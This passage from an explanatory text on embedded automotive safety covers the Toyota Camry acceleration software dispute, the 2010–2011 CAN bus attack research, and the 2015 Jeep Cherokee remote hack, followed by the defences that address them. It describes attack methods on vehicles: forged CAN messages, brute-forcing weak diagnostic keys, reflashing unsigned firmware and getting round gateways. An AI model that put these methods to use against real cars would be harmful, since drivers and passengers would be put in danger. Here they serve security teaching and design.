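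Vehicle tests confirmed that a task could stop running without any fail-safe reacting. Barr lists results for all 24 tasks, and this happened in at least one test for 15 of them. When engineers killed Task X while the cruise control was accelerating a car towards 68 mph, the car went past 90 mph, and the episode lasted about 30 seconds.

### Where the driver's foot was

Cummings (2017), in *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict*, called the accusations against Toyota's software "highly questionable". The most detailed published reply to the experts argues that their account of the crash is not credible. It accepts that any large program is likely to have bugs and leaves aside whether Toyota's did. Its argument starts from Barr's assumption that Bookout did not confuse the pedals, and concerns where her foot was when Task X stopped running.

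- If her foot was on the accelerator, the last throttle command could have been large. But when she then pressed the brake, the brake echo check would have closed the throttle a fifth of a second later.
- If her foot was on the brake, she had already released the accelerator. Task X was still alive then and would have set the command to idle, so its death would have left the throttle at idle.
- If her foot was on neither pedal, the same reasoning applies, except for the few milliseconds between her releasing the accelerator and the next run of Task X.

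The timing makes the second case hard to avoid. The software recalculates the throttle command every 8 milliseconds, so if a driver takes 200 milliseconds to move from one pedal to the other, Task X runs about 25 times during the move. The details of the crash also point towards this case, because Bookout had braked to leave the highway and Barr accepted that the acceleration began somewhere on the exit ramp.

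Task X's death therefore cannot explain the crash unless the brake echo check also failed. Barr testified that the check was not fully reliable, but he did not give the jury his reasons, and it worked in every test he discussed. The cruise-control test ended when the driver braked, and Bookout's cruise control was off. In another test the throttle stayed open for more than 30 seconds with the brake pressed, but the driver had been pressing both pedals when the task died.

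Barr also offered a different explanation, that memory corruption both killed Task X and overwrote the throttle command with a large number. With Bookout's foot already on the brake, the echo check would not have triggered until she fully released the pedal. This fits the evidence that the car sped up when she pumped the brakes, since many drivers do not release the pedal completely between strokes. The critics object that this explanation requires corruption in two specific places, and that Barr identified no bug that caused either.

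The critics are right that nobody showed this happening. But they would be wrong to treat the two corruptions as independent and multiply two small probabilities, because one stray write or overflowing stack can damage several locations. Barr compared memory corruption to a ricocheting bullet, but he presented no evidence that the two locations were close together in memory, or that a single fault would leave a large but valid throttle command in one of them.

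Both sides had interests in the argument. Barr and Koopman testified for the plaintiffs. The engineer who wrote the detailed reply had a company that several car makers later hired. He had not seen Toyota's source code and relied on the trial testimony and slides.

### The crash and the design

The evidence that software caused the crash is weak. Barr acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, partly because restarting the car erases the traces. He relied largely on excluding other causes. Inspectors found no mechanical problem or trapped floor mat, and an expert said that the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle was closed. The 150 feet of skid marks show that Bookout braked, but Toyota also said that she braked, only too late. It is doubtful that the public evidence meets even the civil standard of proof, which requires only that a cause be more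 likely than not.

Koopman's estimate for the whole fleet does not settle the matter. He assumes that a chip suffers about 0.2 dangerous hardware faults per million hours, and that 430,000 Camrys of one model year each run for an hour a day:

$$430{,}000 \times 365 \times \frac{0.2}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 31 \text{ dangerous faults a year}$$

At NASA's rate of one report per 100,000 vehicles a year, the same cars would produce about four reports of unintended acceleration. Hardware faults could account for all four, or for none if few of the 31 faults affect the throttle. The estimate is a good reason to design for such faults, but it is almost no help in determining what happened to a particular car on an exit ramp.

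The evidence that the design was poorly isolated is much stronger, and it does not depend on the crash. NASA, which had no stake in a lawsuit, reported the shared memory more than two years before the trial. In the vehicle tests, tasks died without being detected. The critics themselves rely on the brake echo check to save a driver whose foot was on the accelerator, and that check works only after the driver acts. Given this evidence, the design fails the rule that designers must demonstrate isolation rather than assume it, even if it never hurt anyone.

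In Toyota's defence, no US rule required it to certify engine software, and ISO 26262 did not appear until 2011. British motor-industry guidelines had described safety levels for vehicle software since 1994, but following them was voluntary. NHTSA later published its own work on the hazards of such systems, including *Functional safety assessment of a generic accelerator control system* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2019). The $1.2 billion that Toyota paid in 2014 to resolve a criminal investigation concerned only statements about floor mats and sticking pedals, though people sometimes cite it as proof of faulty software.

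### Private memory and limited time

A memory protection unit with separate limits for each task would have blocked most of the ways software could damage Task X. Under this form of least privilege, only Task X could change the throttle command, and only the operating system could change the table of tasks. Each task would also have its own stack with a forbidden area at the end, so an overflow would raise an exception instead of silently overwriting adjacent data.

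The unit checks only software's writes, so error-correcting memory and mirrored variables are still needed to guard against bits flipped by radiation. None of the three prevents Task X from calculating a wrong number, but putting the fail-safes in a different task, with their own memory, would at least stop one bug from disabling both Task X and the fail-safes.

Tasks can also harm each other by using too much processor time. A standard result in scheduling theory guarantees that $n$ independent, regularly repeating tasks all meet their deadlines, if the most frequent have the highest priority and the total load is no more than

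$$n\left(2^{1/n} - 1\right)$$

For 24 tasks this gives about 70%. Koopman cites a load above 80% on the Camry's processor at 5,000 rpm. Above the limit, tasks are no longer guaranteed to meet their deadlines, but they may still meet them, and NASA saw no missed deadlines in its tests. Koopman's conclusion that tasks would miss deadlines is therefore too strong. But at that load Toyota could not use this calculation to prove that Task X always ran on time. With time budgets like those AUTOSAR's operating system enforces, a spark task stuck in a loop would use up its own budget, and the operating system could stop it before Task X lost its turn.

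### A watchdog that checks every task

A watchdog is a hardware timer that restarts the processor unless software resets the timer regularly. On the Camry, a routine triggered by the hardware clock reset the timer. This routine kept running after most tasks had stopped, so the watchdog did not restart the processor. In Barr's list, only the stopping of the one-millisecond task led to a watchdog restart. Toyota also tried to detect an overloaded processor, but a stopped task reduces the load.

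In a better design, each task adds one to its own counter after each cycle, and a supervisor resets the timer only if every counter matches its expected value. Task X runs every 8 milliseconds, so its counter should rise by five in 40 milliseconds. If it had not risen at all, the supervisor would let the timer expire. The main processor takes about 94 milliseconds to restart, so the driver would regain control of the throttle within roughly 134 milliseconds if the timer expired at once. A car at 30 metres per second, about 67 mph, travels 4 metres in that time.

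Such a restart clears memory and reloads the table of tasks, which fixes a flipped bit but not a repeatable bug. The processor should therefore also record each restart and its cause, but Toyota's did not. According to Barr, the 2005 Prius had a better watchdog and the cheaper 2005 Corolla checked its stack while running, so Toyota used some of these protections in other models.

### A monitor that can close the throttle

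A monitor on a second chip keeps running if any task on the first stops, but it also needs its own sensor inputs. On the Camry, both pedal signals passed through the same input circuit on one chip before reaching the main processor. Koopman calls this a single point of failure, because a fault there could change both signals consistently and leave neither processor with an undamaged copy to compare. He proposes sending the signals from one pedal sensor and one throttle sensor to the main processor and the others to the monitor, each through its own converter. The two chips would then exchange readings and treat a mismatch as a fault.

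The monitor must also be able to act without relying on the main processor or the driver's next action. Barr proposed restarting the engine control module if the driver is braking and the throttle is not closing. He put the cost per car at zero, since the chip already had the inputs, memory and processing time. That figure leaves out the cost of developing and testing the rule, which would need to allow for a driver who briefly presses both pedals. The rule would still have covered the crash as Barr explained it, because it responds to a throttle that isn't closing, whatever the cause.

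In the 2010 Camry, Toyota added a brake override, which closes the throttle when the driver brakes. According to Koopman, the override ran in Task X.

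## The 2010 CAN bus experiments: two networks and a way round the gateway

In the Camry, one program could overwrite another's data because both ran on the same processor. Running them on separate computers removes that path, but the computers still have to exchange messages, and in most cars they do so over a CAN bus. In May 2010, Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego showed in *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* that a laptop on this network could stop the engine and disable the brakes of a moving car.

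The car had two buses with a gateway between them. One served the engine and brakes, and the other mostly served comfort functions. The team found a way round the gateway. They did not name the car, but WIRED later identified it as a 2009 Chevrolet Impala. A General Motors (GM) spokeswoman confirmed the model after a television demonstration, according to Fox News' *GM working to close OnStar security hole dug up by DARPA*.

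### How a CAN bus carries messages

The German supplier Bosch began work on CAN in 1983. Foster and Koscher (2015) explain in *Exploring Controller Area Networks* that ECUs increasingly had to work together. For example, a transmission controller requests less torque from the engine during a gear change, and an airbag controller signals the engine controller to shut off the fuel pump after a crash. A separate wire for every such link would be heavy and expensive, but on a shared bus each ECU needs only one connection.

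A CAN message holds up to eight bytes of data and an identifier, commonly 11 bits long. The identifier usually gives the type of message, such as "vehicle speed", instead of an address. Each ECU's software uses the identifiers to pick out the messages it needs from the bus. The speedometer, cruise control and radio can therefore all use the same speed report from the brake controller.

Only one ECU can send at a time, and CAN resolves conflicts by arbitration, using the identifier as the priority. A 0 on the wires overrides a 1. Each sender compares the wires with the bit it is sending and stops if it sends a 1 but reads a 0.

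Suppose the brake controller sends a message with identifier 100 at the same moment as the radio sends one with identifier 112 (both numbers are invented). In binary these are:

- Brake controller, 100: 00001100100
- Radio, 112: 00001110000

The first six bits are the same, so neither ECU detects the other. At the seventh bit the brake controller sends a 0 and the radio sends a 1. The wires carry the 0, so the brake controller's message continues undamaged, and the radio stops and tries again after that message ends. The message with the lower identifier always goes first, so designers give urgent messages low identifiers. At CAN's top speed of one million bits per second, a full message takes a little over a tenth of a millisecond.

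Arbitration depends on every ECU sending only the identifiers its designer assigned to it, and CAN does not enforce this. An ECU that sends the lowest identifier without pause wins arbitration every time, so the others never get to send. Foster and Koscher note that a good transceiver, the chip that connects an ECU to the wires, detects when the ECU holds the bus at 0 continuously and switches it to receiving only. A rapid stream of valid messages does not trigger this protection.

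### Messages without a sender

A CAN message has no field that identifies its sender, and basic CAN has no way to prove who sent it. Its 15-bit checksum, like AUTOSAR's, guards only against noise. If an intruder takes over the radio, the radio can send a message with the identifier for vehicle speed, and the instrument panel cannot distinguish it from the real one. Every ECU therefore has permission to send anything that any other ECU on its bus may send, which is the opposite of least privilege. (Some carmakers have since added cryptographic authentication to certain messages.)

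The genuine ECU keeps sending too, so the instruments receive both the true and the false speed. An intruder can overcome this by sending false messages much more often. Foster and Koscher report that the Washington and San Diego team flooded the bus with such messages and made the speedometer show 100 mph minus the real speed, so a driver doing 30 mph would have seen 70 mph.

### Two cars and a disused runway

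The team bought two cars of the same model to check that their results did not come from a peculiarity of one vehicle. Koscher (2014), in *Securing Embedded Systems*, his doctoral dissertation, describes three kinds of test:

- On the bench, the team removed ECUs from the car and connected them to a power supply and a laptop.
- On jack stands, they ran the whole car with its drive wheels off the ground.
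- On the runway of a disused airport in Blaine, Washington, one of them drove the car, wearing a helmet. Three others followed in a second car on a parallel road, and one of these sent commands by Wi-Fi to a laptop in the test car.

The laptop ran CarShark, a program the team had written to record and send messages on the bus. They found many useful commands by operating a control, recording the messages that followed and resending them. They found others by sending random data to the car's diagnostic functions, which mechanics use to test components, and watching what happened. An intruder could therefore find dangerous commands without the maker's confidential documents.

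### Engine, brakes, lights and instruments

With the car on jack stands and its wheels turning at 40 mph, the team shut off all the engine's cylinders at once. They could also raise the engine speed briefly or prevent the engine from restarting. On the runway they stopped the engine while the car was moving.

The researchers could lock individual brakes. One random message locked the front left brake, which stayed locked even after they disconnected the battery. They had to keep sending random messages until one released it. They could also release all the brakes and keep them released. When they did this on the runway, the car did not slow down however hard the driver pressed the brake pedal.

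The team turned off the headlights, brake lights and instrument lighting together at 40 mph, which worked only when the light switch was set to automatic. They displayed their own text on the dashboard and falsified the fuel gauge reading. They also controlled the horn, wipers, door locks, heating and radio. Koscher told WIRED that they "basically had complete control of the car except the steering", which was still mechanical in most cars of the time.

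The experiments covered only one model, but Koscher argued that the risks came from the general architecture of modern cars. In 2013, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek obtained similar results on different vehicles, which supports his argument.

### A key that takes a week to guess

Many of the most dangerous commands were legitimate diagnostic commands. A mechanic's test tool must be able to read an ECU's internal state to find a faulty part, and sometimes override that state, for example by operating one brake. Engineers also use the diagnostic port to replace (reflash) an ECU's software.

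The maker's standard protected these functions with a challenge and a response. The ECU sends a number, the challenge, and the tool must reply with the matching key. Each ECU could have one key for reflashing and reading protected memory, and another for overriding its outputs. Each key was 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 possibilities, and the ECU had to accept one attempt every 10 seconds. An intruder who tried them all would need at most

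$$2^{16} \times 10\ \text{s} = 655{,}360\ \text{s} \approx 7.6\ \text{days}$$

and on average half of that. A compromised ECU could attack several others at the same time, so 7.6 days is the limit for the whole car. If the ECUs respond only while the ignition is on, a car driven for an hour a day would reach that limit in about six months. With the ECU removed from the car, the team could shorten the wait by switching it off and on after every two attempts. They found the brake controller's key in about a day and a half.

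At the same rate, a 32-bit key would take more than 1,300 years. A longer key would not have been enough, though, because each ECU always sent the same challenge and accepted the same response. The bus is a broadcast network, so a compromised ECU could record the key when a garage unlocked the brakes and reuse it at any time afterwards.

The maker chose this weak arrangement to keep intruders from reading the algorithm that computes the response from the challenge out of the ECU's memory. With a fixed challenge and response, the ECU does not need to store the algorithm. But according to Koscher, car-tuning enthusiasts already knew many of the algorithms in use.

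### Safeguards that had no effect

The maker's standard also required ECUs to reject dangerous commands in certain conditions, whoever sent them. Several ECUs did not comply:

- An ECU should reject a command to stop communicating if obeying would be unsafe, for instance while the car is moving. The team silenced every major ECU in this way, both on jack stands and on the runway.
- The engine controller should reject reflashing while the engine is running. On the runway it accepted the request, and the engine stopped.
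- An ECU should never reveal its keys. The team read the reflashing key from the memory of the body controller, which manages functions such as locks and lights, without authenticating.
- The telematics unit should accept new software only after a correct response. It ran the exchange of challenge and response but never used the result, so the team could reflash it without any key.

Ordinary testing could easily miss the telematics unit's fault. If a test engineer enters the correct key, the unit accepts new software, as it should. The fault appears only when somebody enters a wrong key or none, a kind of test that the Yorktown's software also lacked.

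The brake controller did better, but only the runway tests showed this. On jack stands, it accepted commands to release the brakes without being unlocked first, even with the front wheels turning at 40 mph. On the runway, it rejected the same commands above 5 mph unless the team had unlocked it. The results probably differed because the rear wheels do not turn on jack stands, which gave the controller contradictory readings.

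This check worked, but the team could override it because they had the key. The standard let a tool with the key override the speed limit because factories need some unsafe commands to test new cars. The override stayed available on the road, protected only by a 16-bit key. The maker could have disabled it permanently when the car left the factory, and then even the correct key would not have released the brakes above 5 mph.

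### The gateway and the unit beside it

The high-speed bus connected the controllers for the engine, brakes and transmission. The low-speed bus connected the radio, heating, door-lock receiver, anti-theft unit, instrument panel and airbag controller. The body controller was on both buses and, in Koscher's description, acted as a firewall between them.

The standard treated the high-speed bus as the more trusted one. It required that anyone reflashing a gateway do so from the high-speed side, so that a compromised radio could not first take over the gateway and then attack the brakes. But the car's telematics unit, part of GM's OnStar service, was also on both buses. It was not officially a gateway, so the rule did not cover it, and it accepted new software only from the low-speed bus. The way round the body controller had three steps:

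1. A device on the low-speed bus sends new software to the telematics unit, which accepts it without a key.
2. The new software copies messages from the low-speed bus to the high-speed bus.
3. The engine and brake controllers receive these messages and cannot tell where they came from.

The team did this with a laptop connected to the low-speed bus. A hacked radio could have done the same, and many owners fit radios that the carmaker has never tested.

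The telematics unit had some reason to be on both buses. OnStar reported crashes, diagnosed engine problems during driving and unlocked doors remotely. On some 2009 models it could also stop a stolen car. But these services need only a small set of messages. If the unit had been on the low-speed bus alone, the body controller could have forwarded those messages and blocked everything else, including commands to release the brakes.

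In 2010 the team assumed that the maker had separated the buses for security. A year later, *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, by Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues from the same group, corrected this. According to industry experts, makers had often separated buses because of bandwidth and the difficulty of integrating parts. The airbag controller's position fits this explanation, since it shared a bus with the radio even though an airbag that fails to open can kill.

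Even a perfect gateway would not have blocked every attack. The team could stop the engine with a forged message reporting that an airbag had opened. The engine controller needs this message after a real crash, and the airbag controller was on the other bus, so the body controller presumably had to pass it on. A gateway that checks only the message cannot distinguish one sent by the airbag controller from one sent by a hacked radio. The designers could have prevented this by giving the airbag controller its own wire to the engine or moving it to the high-speed bus.

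### Entry without touching the car

Press reports on the 2010 paper raised an obvious objection: the researchers had physically connected a laptop, and anyone with that much access could simply cut the brake lines. Checkoway and colleagues called the criticism justified. They then looked for ways in that did not require the attacker to touch the car, and they found one in every category they examined:

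- CD player: it had a leftover update function that replaced its software from a disc with a particular file name, unless the user pressed the right button. A specially modified song also let the attackers send messages on the bus. The song played normally on a PC.
- Garage tool: the device that dealers used to connect a computer to the diagnostic port accepted commands over Wi-Fi without authentication. The team wrote a program that spread from one such device to another and could infect each car that a mechanic connected.
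- Bluetooth: a malicious app on a paired phone could take over the telematics unit. Without a paired phone, an attacker nearby could guess the pairing PIN in about 10 hours on average. Three trials took 13.5, 12.5 and 0.25 hours.
- Mobile network: an attacker could take over the telematics unit by calling its phone number.

The phone attack went through the telematics unit's modem, which turned sounds on a voice call into data. The modem software accepted packets of up to 1,024 bytes, but the program it passed them to was built for packets of no more than about 100 bytes. A longer packet overwrote neighbouring memory and let the caller run code on the unit.

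The slow phone line almost prevented the attack. The attack needed to send more than 300 bytes at about 21 bytes per second, which took at least 14 seconds, but the unit ended the call after 12 seconds unless the caller authenticated. Another bug made the unit accept certain wrong answers to about one challenge in 256, so the attackers could keep calling until they succeeded. The paper's estimate is an average of 128 calls, although the average would be 256 if each call had an independent 1 in 256 chance. A computer can make 256 calls in a few hours.

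Each of these entry points gave the team control of the whole car, because the 2010 work had already shown how to get from one ECU to the others. The CD player, for instance, was not connected to the high-speed bus, but it could reach the telematics unit, which was.

A phone attack also differs from cutting brake lines in scale. A saboteur has to visit every car, whereas someone with a working phone attack can repeat it on any vulnerable car with a signal. The team took over two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and made both chime with a single command. But they were experts with their own cars to study, and they knew of no real attacks. Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego group, told WIRED in 2015 that he had still seen no evidence of any, though he conceded that state-sponsored hackers could have used the method without anyone noticing. The work proves that remote attacks were possible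 but gives little evidence of how likely they were.

Checkoway and colleagues found that nearly all the flaws lay where code from different organizations met. For example, a specialist company supplied the modem software, and the fault was in the code that connected it to the rest of the unit. Carmakers often could not inspect such code because suppliers kept it secret, as Denso did with the software of Toyota's monitor chip.

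### Five years to close one entrance

The researchers privately told GM and the US road-safety regulator about the weaknesses in spring 2010. According to WIRED, GM took nearly five years to protect all the affected cars. In 2011 it had Verizon, its mobile network provider, block OnStar units from connecting to any server except GM's. The block failed about once in every 10 or 12 restarts of the researchers' car, and they demonstrated the attack again in 2012 and 2014. Between November 2014 and early 2015, GM updated the software of millions of OnStar units over the mobile network.

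Savage defended keeping the car's identity secret. He thought GM could not have fixed the problem quickly in 2010, so publicity might have helped attackers more than drivers. Miller thought the secrecy had weakened the effect of the research, and in 2015 he and Valasek named the Jeep they had hacked. Savage's argument is convincing for 2010 but weaker for each year after that, and he said himself that he might choose differently by 2015.

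GM's measures protected the telematics unit from outsiders. None of the measures WIRED describes changed the unit's connection to the brakes, so an attacker who found another flaw in the unit would have had the same control over the car.

### Locking diagnostics and the right to repair

US law has required a diagnostic port in every new car since 1996, mainly so that inspectors can check emissions. Since 2008 the port has had to work over CAN. According to Foster and Koscher, the law requires only limited functions, such as reading the engine speed and retrieving fault codes. Carmakers chose to also offer reflashing and direct control of components through the same port.

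Makers need reflashing to correct small software errors without replacing an ECU, and mechanics need to operate components to test them. The simplest way to protect these functions would be to give strong keys only to the maker's own dealers, but then independent garages and owners could not do many repairs. Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues recognized this conflict in 2010 and pointed to a right-to-repair bill before the US Congress, which would have required makers to share their diagnostic tools and information. However, if every garage has the keys, some will probably leak.

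Strong keys also give less protection than they seem to. In the 2011 garage attack, the commands came from a legitimate workshop's own tool, which had been infected. If the tool had stored the correct keys, the attacker could have used them too.

Rules based on the state of the car avoid much of this conflict. If the brake controller rejects every command to release the brakes while the car is moving faster than 5 mph, with no override, an honest mechanic loses very little, because almost all repairs happen with the car stationary. An independent garage can meet this condition as easily as a dealer. The controller must measure the speed with its own wheel sensors, because an intruder could forge a speed message on the bus.

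Such rules do not stop an intruder from reflashing an ECU while the car is parked and waiting until it moves. To prevent that, the ECU can check new software for the maker's cryptographic signature. Garages can still install official updates, but owners and independent developers cannot install modified engine software unless the maker signs it. Makers and repairers therefore still disagree over modified software, but this dispute is much narrower than one over all diagnostic access.

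The port also needs protection from devices that stay plugged in. Some insurers give drivers a device that records how they drive and sends the data over the mobile network. Foster, Koscher and two colleagues showed in 2015 that an attacker could take over one popular type by text message and gain full access to at least one CAN bus. These devices mostly need to read data, so a gateway behind the port could allow reading but block reflashing and overrides until somebody in the parked car pressed a button.

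GM updated millions of OnStar units remotely, without anyone in the car to approve the change. If the rule had been applied strictly, with a person at the car for every reflash, many owners would probably never have received the fix. The rule would therefore need an exception for updates signed by the maker.

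## The Jeep Cherokee, 2015: from the head unit to the steering, and the defences since

In July 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took partial control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network while a WIRED reporter drove it on a highway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days, and the pair later published their methods.

The Jeep's designers had kept the head unit's main processor off the CAN buses and put a second chip in between. The researchers got past this chip by replacing its program.

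### From the mobile network to the buses

In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015), Valasek and Miller explain that they chose the Cherokee after comparing the networks of many vehicles. They could afford it, and it was one of three models that combined many wireless entry points, a simple network, and features such as automatic parking that require a computer to be able to steer.

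The head unit was on both of the Jeep's CAN buses. One bus served the engine, brakes and steering, and the other mostly served comfort functions such as the heating and seats. The paper's list of units on the comfort bus labels the radio "Not a Bridge". An attacker on the mobile network had three boundaries to cross before reaching the brakes:

- The network service: programs inside the head unit used a service to send each other requests. The service also accepted requests from the mobile network, without a password, and one of its functions ran any command it received. Any device on Sprint's US network could reach it, so Valasek in Pittsburgh could connect to the Jeep in St. Louis.
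- The main processor: it had no access to CAN. From here the pair could change the radio station, set the heating fan and read the car's position, but they could not send CAN messages of their own choosing.
- The second chip: it could send messages on both buses, and it accepted new firmware from the main processor without checking a cryptographic signature. The pair spent several weeks studying its program, then installed a modified version that passed their messages to the buses.

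The main processor had a reason to update the second chip, because updates usually arrived on a USB stick that the main processor read. But this meant the chip that limited the main processor got its program from that same processor. The telematics unit in the 2010 experiments had the same weakness.

### Signed firmware

A signature check would have blocked the attack while still allowing updates. The maker computes a short fingerprint of each new program and signs it with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. Before installing a program, the chip computes the fingerprint itself and checks it against the signature. If an intruder changes a single byte, the fingerprint no longer matches the signature, and the intruder cannot sign a new one without the private key.

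In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) wrote that such a check would have made the attack so much harder that he doubted they would have gone beyond the head unit. This is one attacker's recollection, but he cites a similar case from 2016. Keen Security Lab, a Chinese research group, reached a Tesla Model S's CAN bus from its head unit by reprogramming a gateway that did not verify new code. Tesla then added code signing to the gateway.

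The signature check must run on the receiving chip, from memory that the update cannot change. The Jeep's head unit broke this rule when it updated itself from a USB stick, because the code that verified the update was part of the update. The chip should also refuse old versions, since the maker signed those too, including any with known flaws. A signature does not protect against a bug in the genuine program, so the second chip must still check every request from the main processor.

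### What the researchers could control, and at what speed

The pair could operate the turn signals and door locks and falsify the engine speed on the dashboard by sending the ordinary messages that ECUs exchange during driving. Diagnostic messages also let them stop the engine or disable the brakes, but only at low speed, because most ECUs ignored these messages above 5 to 10 mph.

Accounts of the highway demonstration differ on what the pair disabled. Fowler (2016), in the Associated Press report *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method*, wrote that they had killed the engine. The CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) cites the WIRED article as reporting that they disabled the transmission, and that the driver had to stop and restart the car to recover. The transmission account is more likely to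 be correct, because the engine command in the paper worked only at low speed.

Steering was harder to control because the Jeep checked for conflicting messages. Its parking module sends messages to the power steering specifying how much to turn the wheel. When the pair sent false messages alongside the genuine ones, the car detected the conflict and switched off parking assistance, so a dangerous command led only to the loss of a convenience. By contrast, a 2010 Toyota Prius they had tested earlier acted on whichever brake command arrived more often.

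To bypass the check, the pair first silenced the parking module with a diagnostic message. The message worked only at low speed, so the steering attack did too. WIRED, as quoted by CERT Coordination Center, reported that they could turn the wheel only in reverse.

In August 2016 they showed they could remove the speed limit. Chrysler had forbidden diagnostic mode in the power steering even when the car was parked with its engine running. "We faked the RPMs, faked the speed and put it into diagnostic mode," Miller told Threatpost. The speed check failed because the controller accepted speed messages from the same bus the attackers were using.

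The pair could now turn the wheel sharply at any speed, and one test put the Jeep in a ditch. They could also apply the parking brake while the car was moving and keep it on. According to Fowler, they could make the car speed up as well.

Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) reported that the researchers ran these tests from a laptop plugged into the diagnostic port. Fiat Chrysler replied, in a statement quoted by Edelstein (2016), that they had found no new remote way in and had returned the car to older software. It also argued that its fixes would have prevented a remote version of the attack, which the researchers disputed. They had indeed shown no new way in, but the 2016 work examined what an intruder could do after getting in, and it showed that the 5 mph limit would not protect the driver if somebody found another.

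### The recall, and what closing the port repaired

Fiat Chrysler learned of the exposed service in October 2014, of the unsigned firmware in March 2015 and of the access over the mobile network in May 2015. It released a software update on 16 July, five days before WIRED published its article. Sprint then blocked the service's network port. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) dates the block to 22 July, while FCA US's *Statement* (2015) gives 23 July and Valasek and Miller give 24 July.

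The recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles, and the company mailed their owners a USB stick with the update. By July 2017 it had repaired 1,397,612 of the vehicles, or nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

The researchers had expected a smaller number. In one scan of Sprint's network, they found 2,695 vehicles with the open service and only 21 duplicates. They estimated a total of between 292,000 and 471,000 vehicles, using a formula from wildlife surveys that infers a large population when few animals turn up twice. Such formulas underestimate the population when some members are easier to find than others, and cars in frequent use were probably easier to find.

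Sprint's block stopped long-distance attacks immediately, and owners didn't have to do anything. It did not cover the car's own Wi-Fi, which reached about 30 metres and was active only for the roughly 3% of owners who paid for a mobile hotspot. The software update closed that route too by making the head unit refuse incoming connections.

Neither Valasek and Miller nor the recall report mentions any change to the second chip, the head unit's connection to both buses, or the way ECUs accepted messages. Fiat Chrysler may have changed some of these later. But as publicly described, the repair, much like GM's repair of OnStar, blocked a way into the system and left the path from the head unit to the brakes unchanged.

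NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) concluded that the remedies appeared to have eliminated remote access to vehicle control systems. It found no confirmed hacking in 30 complaints and reports, 26 of which came after the WIRED article. This is only limited reassurance, because the Jeep was bad at detecting attacks. According to Miller, the pair attacked it successfully hundreds of times, and it never reported a problem to Chrysler or took any significant defensive action.

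The CERT Coordination Center recommended that makers go beyond updates and isolate safety-critical systems from telematics, entertainment and diagnostics, or carefully limit access to them.

### A gateway as a table of rules

Many newer cars do this with a central gateway, which can decide what to forward by using a table of rules. Each rule gives the bus on which a message arrives, its identifier, the bus to which it may go, the maximum rate, and the state the car must be in. The gateway discards any message that matches no rule, which is the default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. A small table might look like this (the identifiers and limits are invented):

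| Source bus | Identifier | Destination bus | Maximum rate | Vehicle state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 300 (speed) | Entertainment | 10 per second | Any |
| Entertainment | 710 (start parking) | Driving | 1 per second | Below 5 mph |
| Diagnostic port | 1850 (brake test) | Driving | 10 per second | Stationary |

Suppose a driver moving at 3 mph touches "park" on the screen. The head unit sends message 710 on the entertainment bus. The gateway finds the rule for that bus and identifier, confirms that at least a second has passed since the last such message, and checks the speed. All the conditions hold, so it copies the message to the driving bus, where the parking module takes over.

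Now suppose an intruder controls the head unit:

- A command to turn the wheel, with identifier 520, matches no rule, so the gateway discards it.
- Message 710 at 60 mph fails the speed condition.
- A flood of 500 such messages a second at 3 mph is cut to one.
- A false speed of zero has no effect, because the gateway accepts speed only from the driving bus.
- A single message 710 at 3 mph passes, and the car may start parking when nobody asked it to.

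The gateway cannot stop the last message, because it is identical to a genuine request. The parking module could require the driver to confirm the request with a button that is not connected to the head unit.

These rules would have stopped the steering attack on the Jeep if the head unit had been connected only to the entertainment bus. They work only if the head unit cannot rewrite them, so the gateway also needs signed firmware. The rules for diagnostic messages need particular care because those messages gave the pair most of their control over the Jeep. A 2018 Freightliner truck had a gateway that blocked ordinary messages from the diagnostic port but let diagnostic ones through.

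### Authenticated messages

A gateway cannot check messages that stay on one bus, and basic CAN provides no proof of a message's origin. AUTOSAR's Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC) lets a receiver check that such a message came from a holder of the right secret key. The sender computes an authentication code from the data, a counter and the key. The receiver, which holds the same key, repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ.

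The full code is usually 128 bits long, twice the size of the data field in a classic CAN message, so SecOC sends only part of it. One profile in AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* uses 24 bits of the code and 8 bits of the counter, called the freshness value. Together they take up half of the eight-byte data field.

The counter lets the receiver reject a genuine message that an intruder has recorded and sent again. Suppose the sender's counter reaches 1,000. The message carries only the counter's last eight bits, which equal 232, because 1,000 is three times 256 plus 232. The receiver last accepted 999, so it reconstructs the full value as 1,000, and the code matches. If an intruder replays the message, the receiver has already accepted 1,000, so it uses the next number ending in the same eight bits, which is 1,256. The code it computes with that number doesn't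 match, and it discards the message.

At 100 messages a second, the eight bits repeat every 2.56 seconds. A receiver that misses more than 2.56 seconds of traffic infers the wrong counter and rejects genuine messages until the two sides synchronize again. AUTOSAR's third profile includes a mechanism for resynchronizing them.

An intruder without the key can only guess. Each guess has a chance of 1 in $2^{24}$ of being right, and if the counter moves on each time, earlier failures don't help. At 100 guesses a second, the average time to the first success is

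$$\frac{2^{24}}{100\ \text{per second}} = 167{,}772\ \text{s} \approx 47\ \text{hours}$$

If the correct code stays the same, for instance because the genuine sender is not transmitting, the intruder can try each code only once, and the average time falls to about 23 hours. Both figures assume that the receiver keeps checking messages no matter how many wrong codes it receives.

The protection this gives depends on the command. A false steering command has to be repeated continuously. At 100 messages a second, one second of steering needs 100 correct guesses, which would take over six months on average. Unlocking the doors needs only one correct guess, and an attacker guessing on 1,000 cars at once would succeed on one of them about every three minutes.

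Limiting the receiver to 10 wrong codes a minute would raise the average time to guess a correct code on one car to about three years. But the receiver can't identify who sent the wrong codes, so an intruder could use up the allowance and block the genuine sender too. That would be a nuisance for a door lock, but for a brake command it could be as dangerous as a forgery, so the designer may prefer to have the brake receiver record wrong codes and keep checking new messages.

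### An intruder who holds the key

Authentication does not help if the intruder controls a unit that holds a valid key, because the unit can sign false commands and the receiver will accept them. Makers often keep keys in a protected part of the chip to prevent copying, but that part usually signs whatever the unit's own software sends it.

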